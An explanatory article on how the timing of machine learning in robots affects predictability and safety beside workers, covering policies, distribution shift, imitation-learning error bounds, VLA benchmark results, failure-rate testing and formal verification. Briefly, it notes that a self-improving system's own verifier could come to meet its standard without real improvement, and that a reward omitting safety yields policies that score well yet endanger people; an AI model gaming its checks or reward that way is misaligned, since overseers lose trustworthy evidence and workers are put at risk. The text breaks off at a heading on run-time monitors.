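# Robots that learn before deployment and robots that learn during operation: predictability and safety beside people

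## What is the difference between learning before deployment and learning during operation?

Many robots that work within reach of people now get their behaviour from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a program using examples or trial and error, and no engineer writes out each movement. The learning can end before the robot starts work or continue while it is in service. The timing affects how well people can predict the robot's next movement and how a manufacturer can show that the robot is safe to stand beside.

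Suppose a manufacturer builds two versions of a robot arm that picks metal brackets out of a tray and hands them to a worker at an assembly bench. Engineers train the first version in a laboratory and freeze its program before shipping it, so it runs the same program on its thousandth day as on its first. The second version ships with the same training but keeps adjusting to the worker. It reaches further for someone who sits well back and slows down for someone who fumbles. This adjustment is useful because handovers vary. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) point out in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that the speed of a handover between two people depends on the abilities of both and on the object, such as a glass of water or a bowl of hot soup. The force of a contact also varies greatly between people, so a robot may need a calibration phase for its particular operator.

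### Policies, parameters and training

Both arms run a policy, the function that turns what a robot senses, and any instruction, into its next action. Here the input is a camera picture, the angles of the joints and the force at the gripper, and the output is a small motion of the arm. The policy has parameters, adjustable numbers that determine which output goes with which input, and training sets them. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy with a very large number of parameters. It is a neural network that maps camera images and a spoken or written instruction to robot actions.

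The engineers could train the arm by imitation learning. A person steers it through several hundred handovers. The training procedure then adjusts the policy's parameters until its actions resemble the recorded ones, but the resemblance can be loose. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment by Atkeson and Schaal in which a robot learned from a human to swing up a pendulum. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the demonstrator's because its grip and structure were different. A safety assessment of the demonstration may therefore not hold for what the robot learns.

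In reinforcement learning, the arm gets a score, called the reward, for what it does. The reward might be positive when the worker takes the bracket smoothly and negative when the bracket is dropped. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to favour actions that bring a higher total reward. This depends on exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results to learn from them, so the arm has to make some mistakes. Those mistakes may only dent a few brackets in a laboratory, but Eder and colleagues consider exploration intolerable next to a person.

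Design-time learning ends before the robot goes to work. The first arm has had only this kind of learning, so it runs a fixed policy, meaning one whose parameters cannot change in operation, though its output may still vary with input and chance. In run-time learning, experience gathered at work changes the robot's later behaviour while it stays in service. The second arm does this on top of its factory training.

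The first definition is about parameters and the second is about behaviour. A robot's behaviour can change while all its parameters stay constant, for example when it acts differently on Tuesday because of something it recorded on Monday.

### The cases in between

| Case | What changes once the robot is at work | How often | Who can check the change before the next contact with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
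| Fixed policy | Nothing in the policy; only its inputs vary | Never | The manufacturer, once, before delivery |
| Fixed parameters with memory of recent experience | Stored observations, corrections, skills or programs | Anything from every step to every task | Usually only software; a person can, if the robot waits while someone reviews the new entries |
| Periodic retraining and update | The parameters, all at one time | At each release | The manufacturer or the operating company, before installation |
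| Teaching by the worker on site | The task itself, stored in memory or in parameters | At each lesson | The worker who taught it, by watching a trial run from a distance |
| Continuous parameter updates | The parameters | During work, possibly between two handovers | No person; only software on the robot |

A robot running a fixed program can still vary its motion. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a software agent develops a control program for each of eight manipulation tasks, and the researchers freeze the program before they evaluate it. Each program's decision rules stay constant, but new observations change the values those rules compute, which changes the robot's motion.

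Memory lets a robot use information it received earlier. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a packing robot that can already grasp every part but may still need a demonstration to establish the order, a record of what it has already placed, and evidence from contact that one part fits more tightly than the last. This information changes what the robot does when faced with the same visible scene, without changing its parameters. The system in *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) keeps its earlier programs, experimental results and failure analyses, while the parameters of the underlying model stay fixed. Huang and colleagues note that an external memory can persist indefinitely, whereas a robot can discard an adjustment to its parameters after use, so parameter changes do not always last longer. In either case, an inspector can isolate the effect of experience by blocking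 access to the memory or restoring the old parameters, then running the same task again.

Periodic retraining leaves the most room for a human check. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) treat validating new parameters, releasing them and activating them on a given robot as separate steps, so someone can stop a bad version at any of them. Some systems validate new policies during operation. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), a candidate policy runs for a set number of trials with the old policy as a fallback. The candidate replaces the old policy only after those trials, and the system can revert sooner if the candidate clearly fails. For the arm at the bench, such trials count as a check before contact only if the worker stays out of reach until they are over.

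Teaching on site is harder to classify, because a demonstration can be stored in the robot's memory or change its parameters, and the worker cannot tell which. Eder and colleagues value the method because it lets non-experts instruct the robot, but this also means that the person who judges the result may have no training in risk assessment.

When a robot updates continuously, automated systems do the checking. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) describes frameworks that treat the learning component as a black box and run a high-assurance module in parallel to keep the system safe when the learning component makes mistakes. It matters whether such a checker can itself change. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a verification stage inside the robot's own improvement procedure from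 an evaluator outside it, which the procedure can neither train on nor modify. They want the outside evaluator because a verifier that judged changes to itself could come to meet its own standard without improving. They report that in most current systems a human still makes the final decision on which update to adopt.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

The word covers three different problems, and the timing of learning affects them unequally. Huang and colleagues write a policy in a form that helps to keep them apart. Slightly simplified, it is:

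*a* ~ π( · | *h*, *C*; θ)

Here *h* is the history of observations and actions in the current attempt. *C* is the context, such as instructions, demonstrations and memories of earlier attempts. θ stands for the parameters. The sign ~ means that the robot draws its action *a* at random, using the probabilities the policy assigns to the possible actions.

Suppose a worker wears a reflective glove one day, and no training example contained one. The policy will still return an action, but nobody can predict which, because its response to a new image cannot simply be read off the parameters. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. The problem applies to all five rows of the table, including the frozen arm. Later learning may reduce it once the arm has seen some gloves, but cannot help with the first encounter.

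Chance is a separate source of variation, and it too can occur in every row. With the same picture, memory and parameters, the arm may pass to the left of a coffee cup on one run and to the right on the next, because it draws its actions from a probability distribution. Designers can remove this variation by having the robot always take the most probable action. If they keep it, testers can estimate how often each path occurs by running repeated trials. Reinforcement learning during operation tends to reintroduce it, because many methods explore by choosing some actions at random.

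The frozen arm cannot change the rule that leads from input to output. Continuous updates shift θ during the working day, periodic retraining changes it only at each release, and teaching on site changes either θ or *C* with each lesson. Memory is harder to classify. If the memory counts as part of the input, the rule is constant, and an engineer with access to the stored records could reconstruct the probabilities behind any past action. But the worker sees only the bench, where the arm responds to the same scene differently than it did the day before. The engineer's view is useful for investigating an accident, but the worker's view is the one that matters when someone is about to put a hand out.

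A changing rule also weakens old evidence, which the other two problems do not. Ten thousand handovers without incident are good evidence about an arm with fixed parameters at the same bench, even if its behavior is partly random. They are weaker evidence about an arm whose parameters have since changed, and how much weaker depends on the size and direction of the change.

### Hazard, risk and the safety case

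The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm, in *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft revision of its general standard for machine designers. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A moving arm with a sharp-edged bracket in its gripper is a hazard however it learned to move. Learning changes the risk because it affects how often the gripper reaches a spot where someone's hand already is, and at what speed. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on machine learning, lists comparable changes for a self-optimising transport vehicle: higher speed and acceleration, sudden changes of direction, and movement through areas without enough clearance.

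A safety function is a machine function that reduces a risk and whose failure would increase that risk. On the handover arm, it might be a sensor circuit that stops all motion when a hand comes too close to the moving joints. The circuit need not involve learning, even if everything else about the arm's motion does.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, divides the basis for any certificate into claims, evidence and argument. A claim often sets a numerical limit on the probability of failure, with lower limits for worse outcomes. For catastrophic failure of an airborne system, the customary limit is one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby also distinguishes uncertainty about whether the bad outcome will occur from uncertainty about how far to trust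 the process that produced the estimate of its likelihood. A policy that changes after the assessment adds to the second uncertainty even if the true risk has gone down.

### When behaviour is settled

Factories long kept people safe from robots by fencing the robots off. The manufacturer had to demonstrate that the isolation worked, which Eder and colleagues note is usually much easier than demonstrating anything about the robot's own technology. An arm that hands parts to people cannot be fenced off. When Eder and colleagues were writing, ISO was preparing TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. They found that its approach assumed that the finished hardware, software, workplace and task would all be available for hazard analysis before the robot started work, and that every hazardous operating condition could be predicted and countered in advance.

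When a worker teaches the arm a new task, the first assumption no longer holds, because the task did not exist when the experts made their analysis. The operator identifies, defines and trains it. Eder and colleagues conclude that with on-site learning, behaviour becomes final during deployment instead of design, and that at least part of the assurance has to move to deployment as well. Each newly learned task needs its own assurance, and so does the learning process, during which the teacher stands next to a robot that does not yet do the job properly.

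The proposed remedy, which comes from Rushby, is to check the system's behaviour against a set of requirements while it runs and block whatever fails. An assessor would make the same comparison at design time if the behaviour were fixed then, but a computer can make it during operation if the comparison can be automated. An advantage of checking later is that the check need only cover what can follow from the current state, perhaps only a short way ahead, whereas a designer has to anticipate every state the system could reach. Rushby limits the proposal to automated calculations and excludes human judgement. A monitor can enforce a rule such as "stay below this speed within half a metre of a hand" if the sensors are good enough, but "do not startle the worker" is much harder to write in a form a computer can check.

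The second assumption, that operating conditions are known, is doubtful for frozen robots too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that design-time evidence alone cannot guarantee that a system with learned components will show only the behaviours its designers anticipated. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual reinforcement learning, accepts that people can test a fixed policy at length and catalogue its failures before release. But it argues that conditions change, so the policy either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention that carries its own risks. The strength of this objection depends on the workplace. At a bench with one tray, one kind of bracket and one experienced operator, a frozen policy might work for years. The intervention that the paper counts as a drawback also lets someone examine the new version before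 it is used beside the worker.

ISO instead bases its distinction on the limits within which a machine may act. The 2021 report gives the example of a type of laser cutter that learns from failed attempts to lift out finished parts and shares what it learns with other machines of the same type. ISO sees no added hazard, because guards keep people away from the cutting table. The transport vehicle may vary its route and speed within a predetermined boundary, with sensors that slow or stop it near bystanders, and ISO holds that ordinary risk assessment can fully address such a machine. The report does not apply to machines designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects. (The 2025 draft adds a reference to "self-evolving behaviour", a term also used in EU law, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* shows.) A speed limit and a bounded workspace would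 still apply to both versions of the arm, whatever either learned. But the 2021 report lists human-machine interaction inside the boundary as undetermined, and the worker's hand is inside the boundary at every handover.

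## Why can a robot that has stopped learning still behave unexpectedly?

A robot with a fixed policy always uses the same rule to turn inputs into outputs, but it can still behave unexpectedly for several other reasons. Some of these are easier for a tester to find than others.

### Gaps in the training data

Most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give the quantity that training minimises. Slightly simplified, it is:

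L(θ) = − Σ log π(*a* | *o*, *l*; θ)

The sum runs over every recorded step, where *o* is what the robot sensed, *l* is the instruction and *a* is the demonstrator's action. It falls as the policy makes the demonstrator's actions more probable in the recorded situations. A situation that nobody recorded adds no term, so the policy's response there is a by-product of fitting the recorded ones.

If the tray of brackets stood on the left of the bench in every demonstration, a policy can fit those recordings either by finding the tray in the picture or by always reaching left. Both rules produce the same behavior as long as the tray stays on the left. But if a worker moves the tray to the right and rests a hand where it used to be, a robot that learned to reach left will reach toward the hand.

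In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered scenes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. When they moved an object, the robot arm often reached for the old location. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed its gripper on nothing.

Distribution shift can also begin after release, such as when suppliers change a part's finish or people change their habits around the robot. A monitor can flag some unfamiliar inputs. Gao and colleagues add that the task, the surroundings and the robot's body can change together, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure.

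### Small errors that carry the robot into unfamiliar states

Most statistical learning assumes that test cases don't depend on the learner's earlier answers. A robot breaks this assumption because each action changes the next camera image. If the arm grips a bracket slightly crooked, the next image shows a crooked bracket that never appeared in the demonstrations, and the next action is likely to be worse. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on how much worse the robot performs than its demonstrator grows with the square of the task's length. A safety filter that alters an action can also push the arm into unfamiliar states.

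Suppose a run lasts *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Let ε*ₜ* be the probability that the policy would disagree with the expert at step *t*, in the situations the expert reaches. Let ε be the average of these probabilities, so they add up to ε*T*.

1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done and has met the same situations. The probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is therefore at most ε*ₜ*.
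2. After that mistake, assume the worst, which is that every remaining step costs 1. The mistake then adds at most *T* − *t* + 1 to the total, and this is never more than *T*.
3. Multiply the probability by the added cost and sum over all steps. With *J* for the expected total cost, π for the policy and π* for the expert:

*J*(π) − *J*(π*) ≤ Σ ε*ₜ*(*T* − *t* + 1) ≤ *T* Σ ε*ₜ* = ε*T*²

With a mistake rate of ε = 0.001 per step and a run of *T* = 500 steps, the upper bound is 250 bad steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the total would be ε*T* = 0.5. A 500-step run takes about 33 seconds at 15 actions per second, the control rate in *SafeStage* (2026), a simulated safety test.

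The figure of 250 is an upper limit, which a policy reaches only if its mistakes fall at the very start. A policy that errs half the time on the first step, and never again in situations the expert would encounter, also has an average error of 0.001, but in half its runs every step is costly. If the chance of error is instead 0.001 at every step and the robot never recovers, the expected number of costly steps is about 107. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of *T* and ε*T*², since a run cannot contain more costly steps than it has steps.

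Robots can often recover from mistakes, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) builds a training method, DAgger, around this. The robot runs its current policy, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action. Engineers then retrain on all the data so far and repeat, so the examples come to include situations caused by the policy's own mistakes. The extra penalty for mistakes is then at most *u*ε*T* plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations visited in training, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert could always repair a slip in five steps, the main term would fall from 250 to 2.5. If a slip breaks a glass, *u* may be close to *T*, and the advantage disappears.

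DAgger's guarantee requires roughly *uT* rounds of training and an expert who can give the right action for every awkward position the robot gets into. It also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which large neural networks generally do not have. Collecting the data means letting the robot run a flawed policy, which is a reason to do it in a laboratory before release.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed the quadratic growth without querying the expert further. They analysed the logarithmic loss given above, whereas the 2010 analysis had counted wrong actions. They also bounded the probability *p* that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of adding up a separate risk for each step. The lost reward is at most *R* × *p*, where *R* is the largest total reward a run can earn, and *p* shrinks in inverse proportion to the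 number of demonstrations, however long the run. The loss therefore grows linearly with the length of the run if every step earns a reward, but doesn't depend on length if only the outcome is rewarded.

This result assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy, that it uses the same parameters at every step, and that the expert is deterministic. If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues confirmed the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, but caution that it may not hold for a network that cannot represent the expert's policy.

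Robot arms pose a further difficulty because their joint angles are continuous. A policy almost never matches the expert exactly, so a count of "wrong" actions would include nearly every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that the earlier analyses therefore rely on error measures that no learner can make small in this setting. They prove that in some systems the error of a smooth, deterministic policy grows exponentially with the length of the run, even though the machine damps out disturbances. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of positions avoid the problem.

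Action chunking, in which the policy issues several actions at once, can reduce the build-up of error. In one simulation of a deliberately hard case, chunks of four or eight actions did so, although over long runs sending no command at all did better than any learned policy. Chunking can also delay a robot's reaction to people nearby. At 15 actions per second, a chunk of eight lasts about half a second, and an arm that completes the chunk without checking new images will not react to a hand that arrives during that time.

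### Differences between simulator and world

Engineers often train policies in simulation because mistakes there do no physical damage. They have to assume values for mass, friction and delay, and the policy learns what works under those assumptions. A grip force that always held a simulated bracket may let a real one slip if it has a film of oil on it. The camera may not help, because an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, as Gao and colleagues note. They also point out that the world keeps moving while the robot computes, so a target's position can be out of date before the arm gets there.

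Simplified collisions in a simulator can give a misleading picture of how a real robot will behave. Some navigation simulators let a robot that hits an obstacle slide along it and carry on. A policy that depends on this would scrape a real robot along a door frame or someone's leg. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) runs the same frozen navigation policies under two different collision rules to test how much the results depend on the rule.

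### A reward that omits something people care about

A reward that counts only the brackets taken and dropped does not measure how close each one passes to the worker's face. If a fast swing past the head saves a second, training will favour it and produce a policy that scores well but that people would not want to stand beside. More training with the same reward does not help, because the policy already does what earns a high reward.

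The usual measure of success for VLAs has the same omission, because it records only whether the object ended up in the right place. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined simulated runs using limits that this measure leaves out, including 200 newtons of contact force, a 5 millimetre displacement of a bystander object and a 15 degree tilt of an object in transport. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO runs, yet 18–28% of their runs broke at least one limit. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one. The more successful policy was also not always the safer one. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but stayed within the limits in fewer runs (72.0% against 77.4%).

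Some of these violations are minor, such as moving a salt shaker 6 millimetres. Most VLAs learn from demonstrations, so the study exposes a weakness in the success measure more than in any particular reward. But a reward that used the same measure would have the same weakness. When Fan and colleagues trained one policy further with safety labels included, its rate of safe runs on one group of tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, which suggests that the lack of a safety term caused part of the problem.

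### Random sampling in diffusion and flow-matching policies

Many recent VLAs produce an action by starting from random numbers. In a flow-matching policy, the computer draws a vector of noise and the network moves it in small steps towards an action that suits the picture and the instruction. A diffusion policy produces its action by repeatedly removing noise.

Designers accept the resulting variation because demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half passed to the left of a coffee cup and half to the right, a network trained to output one average action might steer into the cup. A policy that samples its actions can pick one side. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion also reduced the build-up of error in their hard case, where the expert had only one way of doing the task. Removing the randomness could therefore make the arm less reliable.

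Rare dangerous draws are easy to miss in testing. If one draw in a thousand leads to a bad swing, a tester who runs the same handover a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. *SafeStage* runs the policy repeatedly in a fixed scene, which separates this kind of variation from the effect of the scene. Running many different scenes once each mixes the two.

### Camera position and wording

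Small changes to the camera or the instruction can also alter what a VLA does. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one aspect of LIBERO's scenes at a time. *DIVA* (2026), which uses the same suite, counts 10,030 variants, including 1,599 with a shifted camera. Under the official rules, a policy trains only on the standard demonstrations and attempts each variant once. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for four of the models.

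| Change to the scene | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| External camera | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
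| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Changes to the camera's position and the robot's starting pose hurt performance the most. In a workplace, a cleaner could knock the camera's tripod, or a worker could push the arm aside. A wrist camera helps because it moves with the gripper, so its view changes little when someone shifts the external camera.

Rewording an instruction may reduce performance only modestly because the robot is largely ignoring the instruction. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Such a robot may not respond when a worker corrects it by saying "no, the other one".

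In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou and colleagues ran three models for 50 episodes per task and also found that replacing the instruction with "xxx" produced nearly the same motion. The paper's introduction reports severe sensitivity to paraphrased instructions, but its results appear to show st
able performance. The findings on object position are clearer. Models that succeeded in over 90% of the standard LIBERO tests failed completely once the object was moved beyond 0.2 of the simulator's distance units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for the newer π0.5. The standard tests had not revealed this because they repeat the training tasks with barely visible differences in position.

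Newer models do much better overall. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an 87.8% success rate across LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5. But its success rate is only 60.9% when the camera moves, 14.9 points below the best competing model.

More varied training can fix much of the camera problem. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) starts from a policy trained on a single viewpoint, which scored 91.1% from that viewpoint but 16.8% with shifted cameras. Adding other viewpoints to the training raised the score with shifted cameras to 74.7% but lowered the score from the original viewpoint to 78.7%. The most successful method trained the network to give the same action when shown the same scene from two cameras. It scored 87.2% with shifted cameras and 94.2% from the original viewpoint. These results are good evidence that missing data caused the failures,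 but they cover only variations that somebody thought to include.

There is less evidence from real robot arms. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports tests with cameras turned 5, 10 and 15 degrees from their training positions during five household tasks. It also shows its own model, trained from five viewpoints, working with a hand-held camera.

### Failed tasks and dangerous motions

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO count completed tasks. A failure may be a gripper that closes on air, an arm that stops, or an arm that sweeps across the table at head height, and only the last could hurt a person sitting there. A success rate of 4.3% therefore doesn't mean that the robot was dangerous in 95.7% of attempts.

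Other tests do record dangerous motion. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) report in *VLPSA* that π0.5 without added protection avoided collisions in only 23.1% of cases in SafeLIBERO, a simulated test of collision avoidance. *Successful but Unsafe* uses the term "dirty success" for a run that reaches its goal after hitting something on the way, a case that ordinary scoring misses.

*RedVLA* (2026) describes tests on two physical Franka arms, a common research model, running π0 and π0.5. The arms completed more than 90% of runs on three ordinary pick-and-place tasks. After the researchers added hazards to the scenes, the arms acted unsafely in more than 80% of trials. Each task had only ten trials, and the researchers chose the hazards to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't estimate how often the arms would act unsafely on a normal working day. The result does show that a policy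 that reliably completes ordinary tasks may have no tendency to avoid harm when hazards are present. In a small pilot on a different physical arm, Fan and colleagues also found runs that completed the task but broke a safety limit.

None of these figures measures injury to a person, and the scenes in SafeVLA-Bench contain no people. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) places a simulated person beside the arm and varies the wording of the instructions. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) combines hazards such as excessive force with changes in viewpoint and lighting across 66 scenarios. These tests are more relevant to a manufacturer of the handover arm, although a simulated person cannot flinch or lean in the way a real one does.

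### What fixing the policy secures

Freezing the parameters removes none of these causes, but it lets engineers test the same version again. They can run one policy on the same episodes in the same order, with the same random seed (the number that determines the computer's random draws), and change only one condition. *Successful but Unsafe* compares its two collision rules this way, so a difference in the results comes from the change of rule.

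Engineers can investigate a near miss by replaying it. If the arm logged its camera frames, joint readings, instruction, any stored memory and the random seed, they can feed these back through the frozen parameters and get the same command. They can then edit one input, such as by painting a reflective glove out of the picture, and check whether the command changes. Without the seed, they can only run the model many times and estimate how likely the bad command was. The software and processor also have to match, since small rounding differences can alter an action. Replay reproduces only the robot's command, so engineers still need other evidence to explain how the bracket slipped or why the worker leaned forward.

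Once they have found the cause, they will probably retrain the policy, which produces a new version. They then have to rerun all the old tests on it, because fixing one problem can worsen performance elsewhere. For example, training on mixed cameras lowered success from the original viewpoint by 12.4 points.

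## What can testing, verification and monitoring show about a fixed policy?

Freezing a policy lets engineers accumulate evidence about it, but finding a rare failure may take an impractical number of test hours.

### Hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *N* hours is then e^(−λ*N*). After *N* clean hours, engineers can reject, with 95% confidence, every rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies e^(−λ*N*) = 0.05, so

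λ = −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3/*N*

Machine builders grade safety functions with ISO 13849-1, whose Performance Levels run from a to e. At level d, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, aligns its requirements with the current version of ISO 13849-1, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026).

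To demonstrate level d by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 million failure-free hours, or 125 days of continuous work by 1,000 robots. A single failure would raise this to about 4.7 million hours. The function's true failure rate also has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At half the limit, the function has only a 22% chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure, and at a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

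Ten thousand handovers without a failure, at one a minute, take 167 hours. After that test, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.018 per hour, which is 18,000 times the limit for level d. That limit applies to the safety function, such as the circuit that stops the arm. It would apply to the policy only if people relied on the policy to keep the worker safe.

The 3/*N* rule assumes that the test hours are independent, that the policy stays the same and that test conditions match those of use. Repeating nearly the same handover a thousand times at one bench may provide little more evidence than the first ten. The rule stops applying after a policy update, or when a worker wears a reflective glove that nobody wore during the tests.

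Manufacturers usually calculate a stop circuit's failure rate from its layout and from data on how often its relays and sensors break down, rather than running it for millions of hours. This method doesn't work for a neural network's mistakes, which come mostly from what it learned. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), India's unchanged adoption of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, classes a failure with a definite cause in the design as systematic, meaning that only a change to the design or to the way people make or use the machine can remove it. Every copy of the robot has such a flaw from the first day.

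### Staged hazards and simulation

Engineers can save time by testing the dangerous moments directly. Suppose workplace records show that a hand reaches into the tray during the arm's descent once every 1,000 hours, and that this is the only situation in which the arm could hurt someone. Engineers could stage it 3,000 times with a dummy hand, which would take 50 hours at one trial a minute. If the arm avoids the hand every time, the chance of a failure per event is at most about 0.001. With one event every 1,000 hours, that means at most about one failure in a million hours.

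TR 5469 supports giving rare but severe events a larger share of the test data than they have in real life. This reduces the amount of testing needed only if the records are accurate and the list of dangerous situations is complete. Staged tests can miss faults that nobody thought to include, so the report also recommends open-ended physical testing to find unknown hazards.

Simulation makes it possible to run thousands of scenes, including ones too dangerous to stage, but its errors carry over into the result. Engineers can correct for them by repeating a small sample of the simulated scenes on the real robot. Their estimate of the real failure rate is then

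(failure rate in all simulated scenes) + (real minus simulated failure rate in the repeated scenes)

Suppose the arm fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated handovers. Engineers then run another 200 handovers both in simulation and on the real arm. Three fail in both, one fails only in simulation and three fail only in reality. The failure rate in this sample is 3% in reality and 2% in simulation, so the engineers add one percentage point to the 2% from the 10,000 simulated handovers and get a final estimate of 3%. Its standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.2 from the 200 real trials alone. Without a simulator, they would need about 287 real trials to get the same precision, so the simulated runs replaced about 87 real ones.

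A simulator that agreed with reality more often would save more real trials, but confirming that agreement also takes real trials. Even if all 200 pairs matched, the simulator could miss failures in up to 1.5% of real handovers, by the 3/*N* rule. The method is useful for measuring common failures and comparing policies, but it cannot establish a failure rate of one in a million from a few hundred real trials.

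According to TR 5469, engineers should show that a simulator suits the purpose of the test, can reveal the faults being tested for, implements its equations correctly and reproduces real measurements before they rely on it. Some effects, such as the way hardware delays build up in a feedback loop, are hard to simulate, so they should be covered by physical tests.

### Bounds from the training data

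PAC-Bayes theory gives a bound on how a policy will perform in new environments, using the same environments in which engineers trained it. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Majumdar and Goldstein applied it to robot controllers in *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018). Before training, engineers choose a probability distribution *P* over possible policies. Training turns it into another distribution, *Q*, and the robot draws its policy from *Q*. If each run has a cost between 0 and 1, a common form of the bound is

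*C*(*Q*) ≤ *Ĉ*(*Q*) + √{ [KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/δ)] / 2*n* }

Here *C* is the average cost in new environments and *Ĉ* is the average cost in the *n* training environments. KL(*Q*‖*P*) measures how far training moved the distribution, so the bound loosens when the policy has adapted closely to its training data. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments.

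With 1,000 training benches, a 5% failure rate on them, a KL term of 20 and δ = 0.05, the PAC-Bayes upper bound on the failure rate on new benches is about 17%. Testing on another 1,000 benches with the same 5% failure rate would give an upper bound of roughly 6%, but engineers would have to build those extra benches. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when environments are expensive to build and engineers need all of them for training.

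The bound is too loose for safety functions. Tighter versions shrink in proportion to 1/*n* when the policy never fails in training, but they still need millions of environments to bound the failure rate at one in a million. The theorem also covers only the average over policies drawn from *Q*, so a single policy could be worse. It assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, which may not hold if a factory buys the arm and installs brighter lamps.

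### Mathematical proof

Formal verification uses software to try to prove that a policy's output obeys a rule for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody tests. Engineers specify the set, such as all pictures in which each pixel's brightness differs from that in a given photograph by at most 1%. They also specify the rule, such as a commanded speed below 250 millimetres per second.

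Many networks consist of units that output max(0, *x*), where *x* is a weighted sum of their inputs. Each unit is either on or off, and for any fixed combination of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verification tools avoid checking most of them by calculating a range of possible values for each unit and using those ranges to calculate the ranges for the next layer.

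These ranges can be too wide. If two units both compute max(0, *x*) for the same *x* between 0 and 1, each has a range of 0 to 1. Subtracting one from the other always gives 0, but a calculation that treats the ranges separately gives a range of −1 to 1. The tool then has to split the problem into smaller cases or stop without an answer. Deeper networks accumulate more of this excess width.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 units each. Tools have since become far more capable, and the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though only for questions about small changes to given images. The robot policy OpenVLA has about 50 times as many parameters, roughly 7 billion. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning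 for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) found that most design-time methods did not scale to the large networks typical of robot vision. In 2024, TR 5469 still described scaling such guarantees to large, mixed networks as a challenge.

A second obstacle to proof would remain even with more computing power. The requirement that the gripper never hit a hand concerns the physical world, but a VLA's input is pixels, and nobody can specify the set of all images that contain a hand. Proof is more practical for a small network that receives a measured distance and outputs a speed limit, although the proof does not show that the measurement was correct.

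### Monitors that look for trouble during operation

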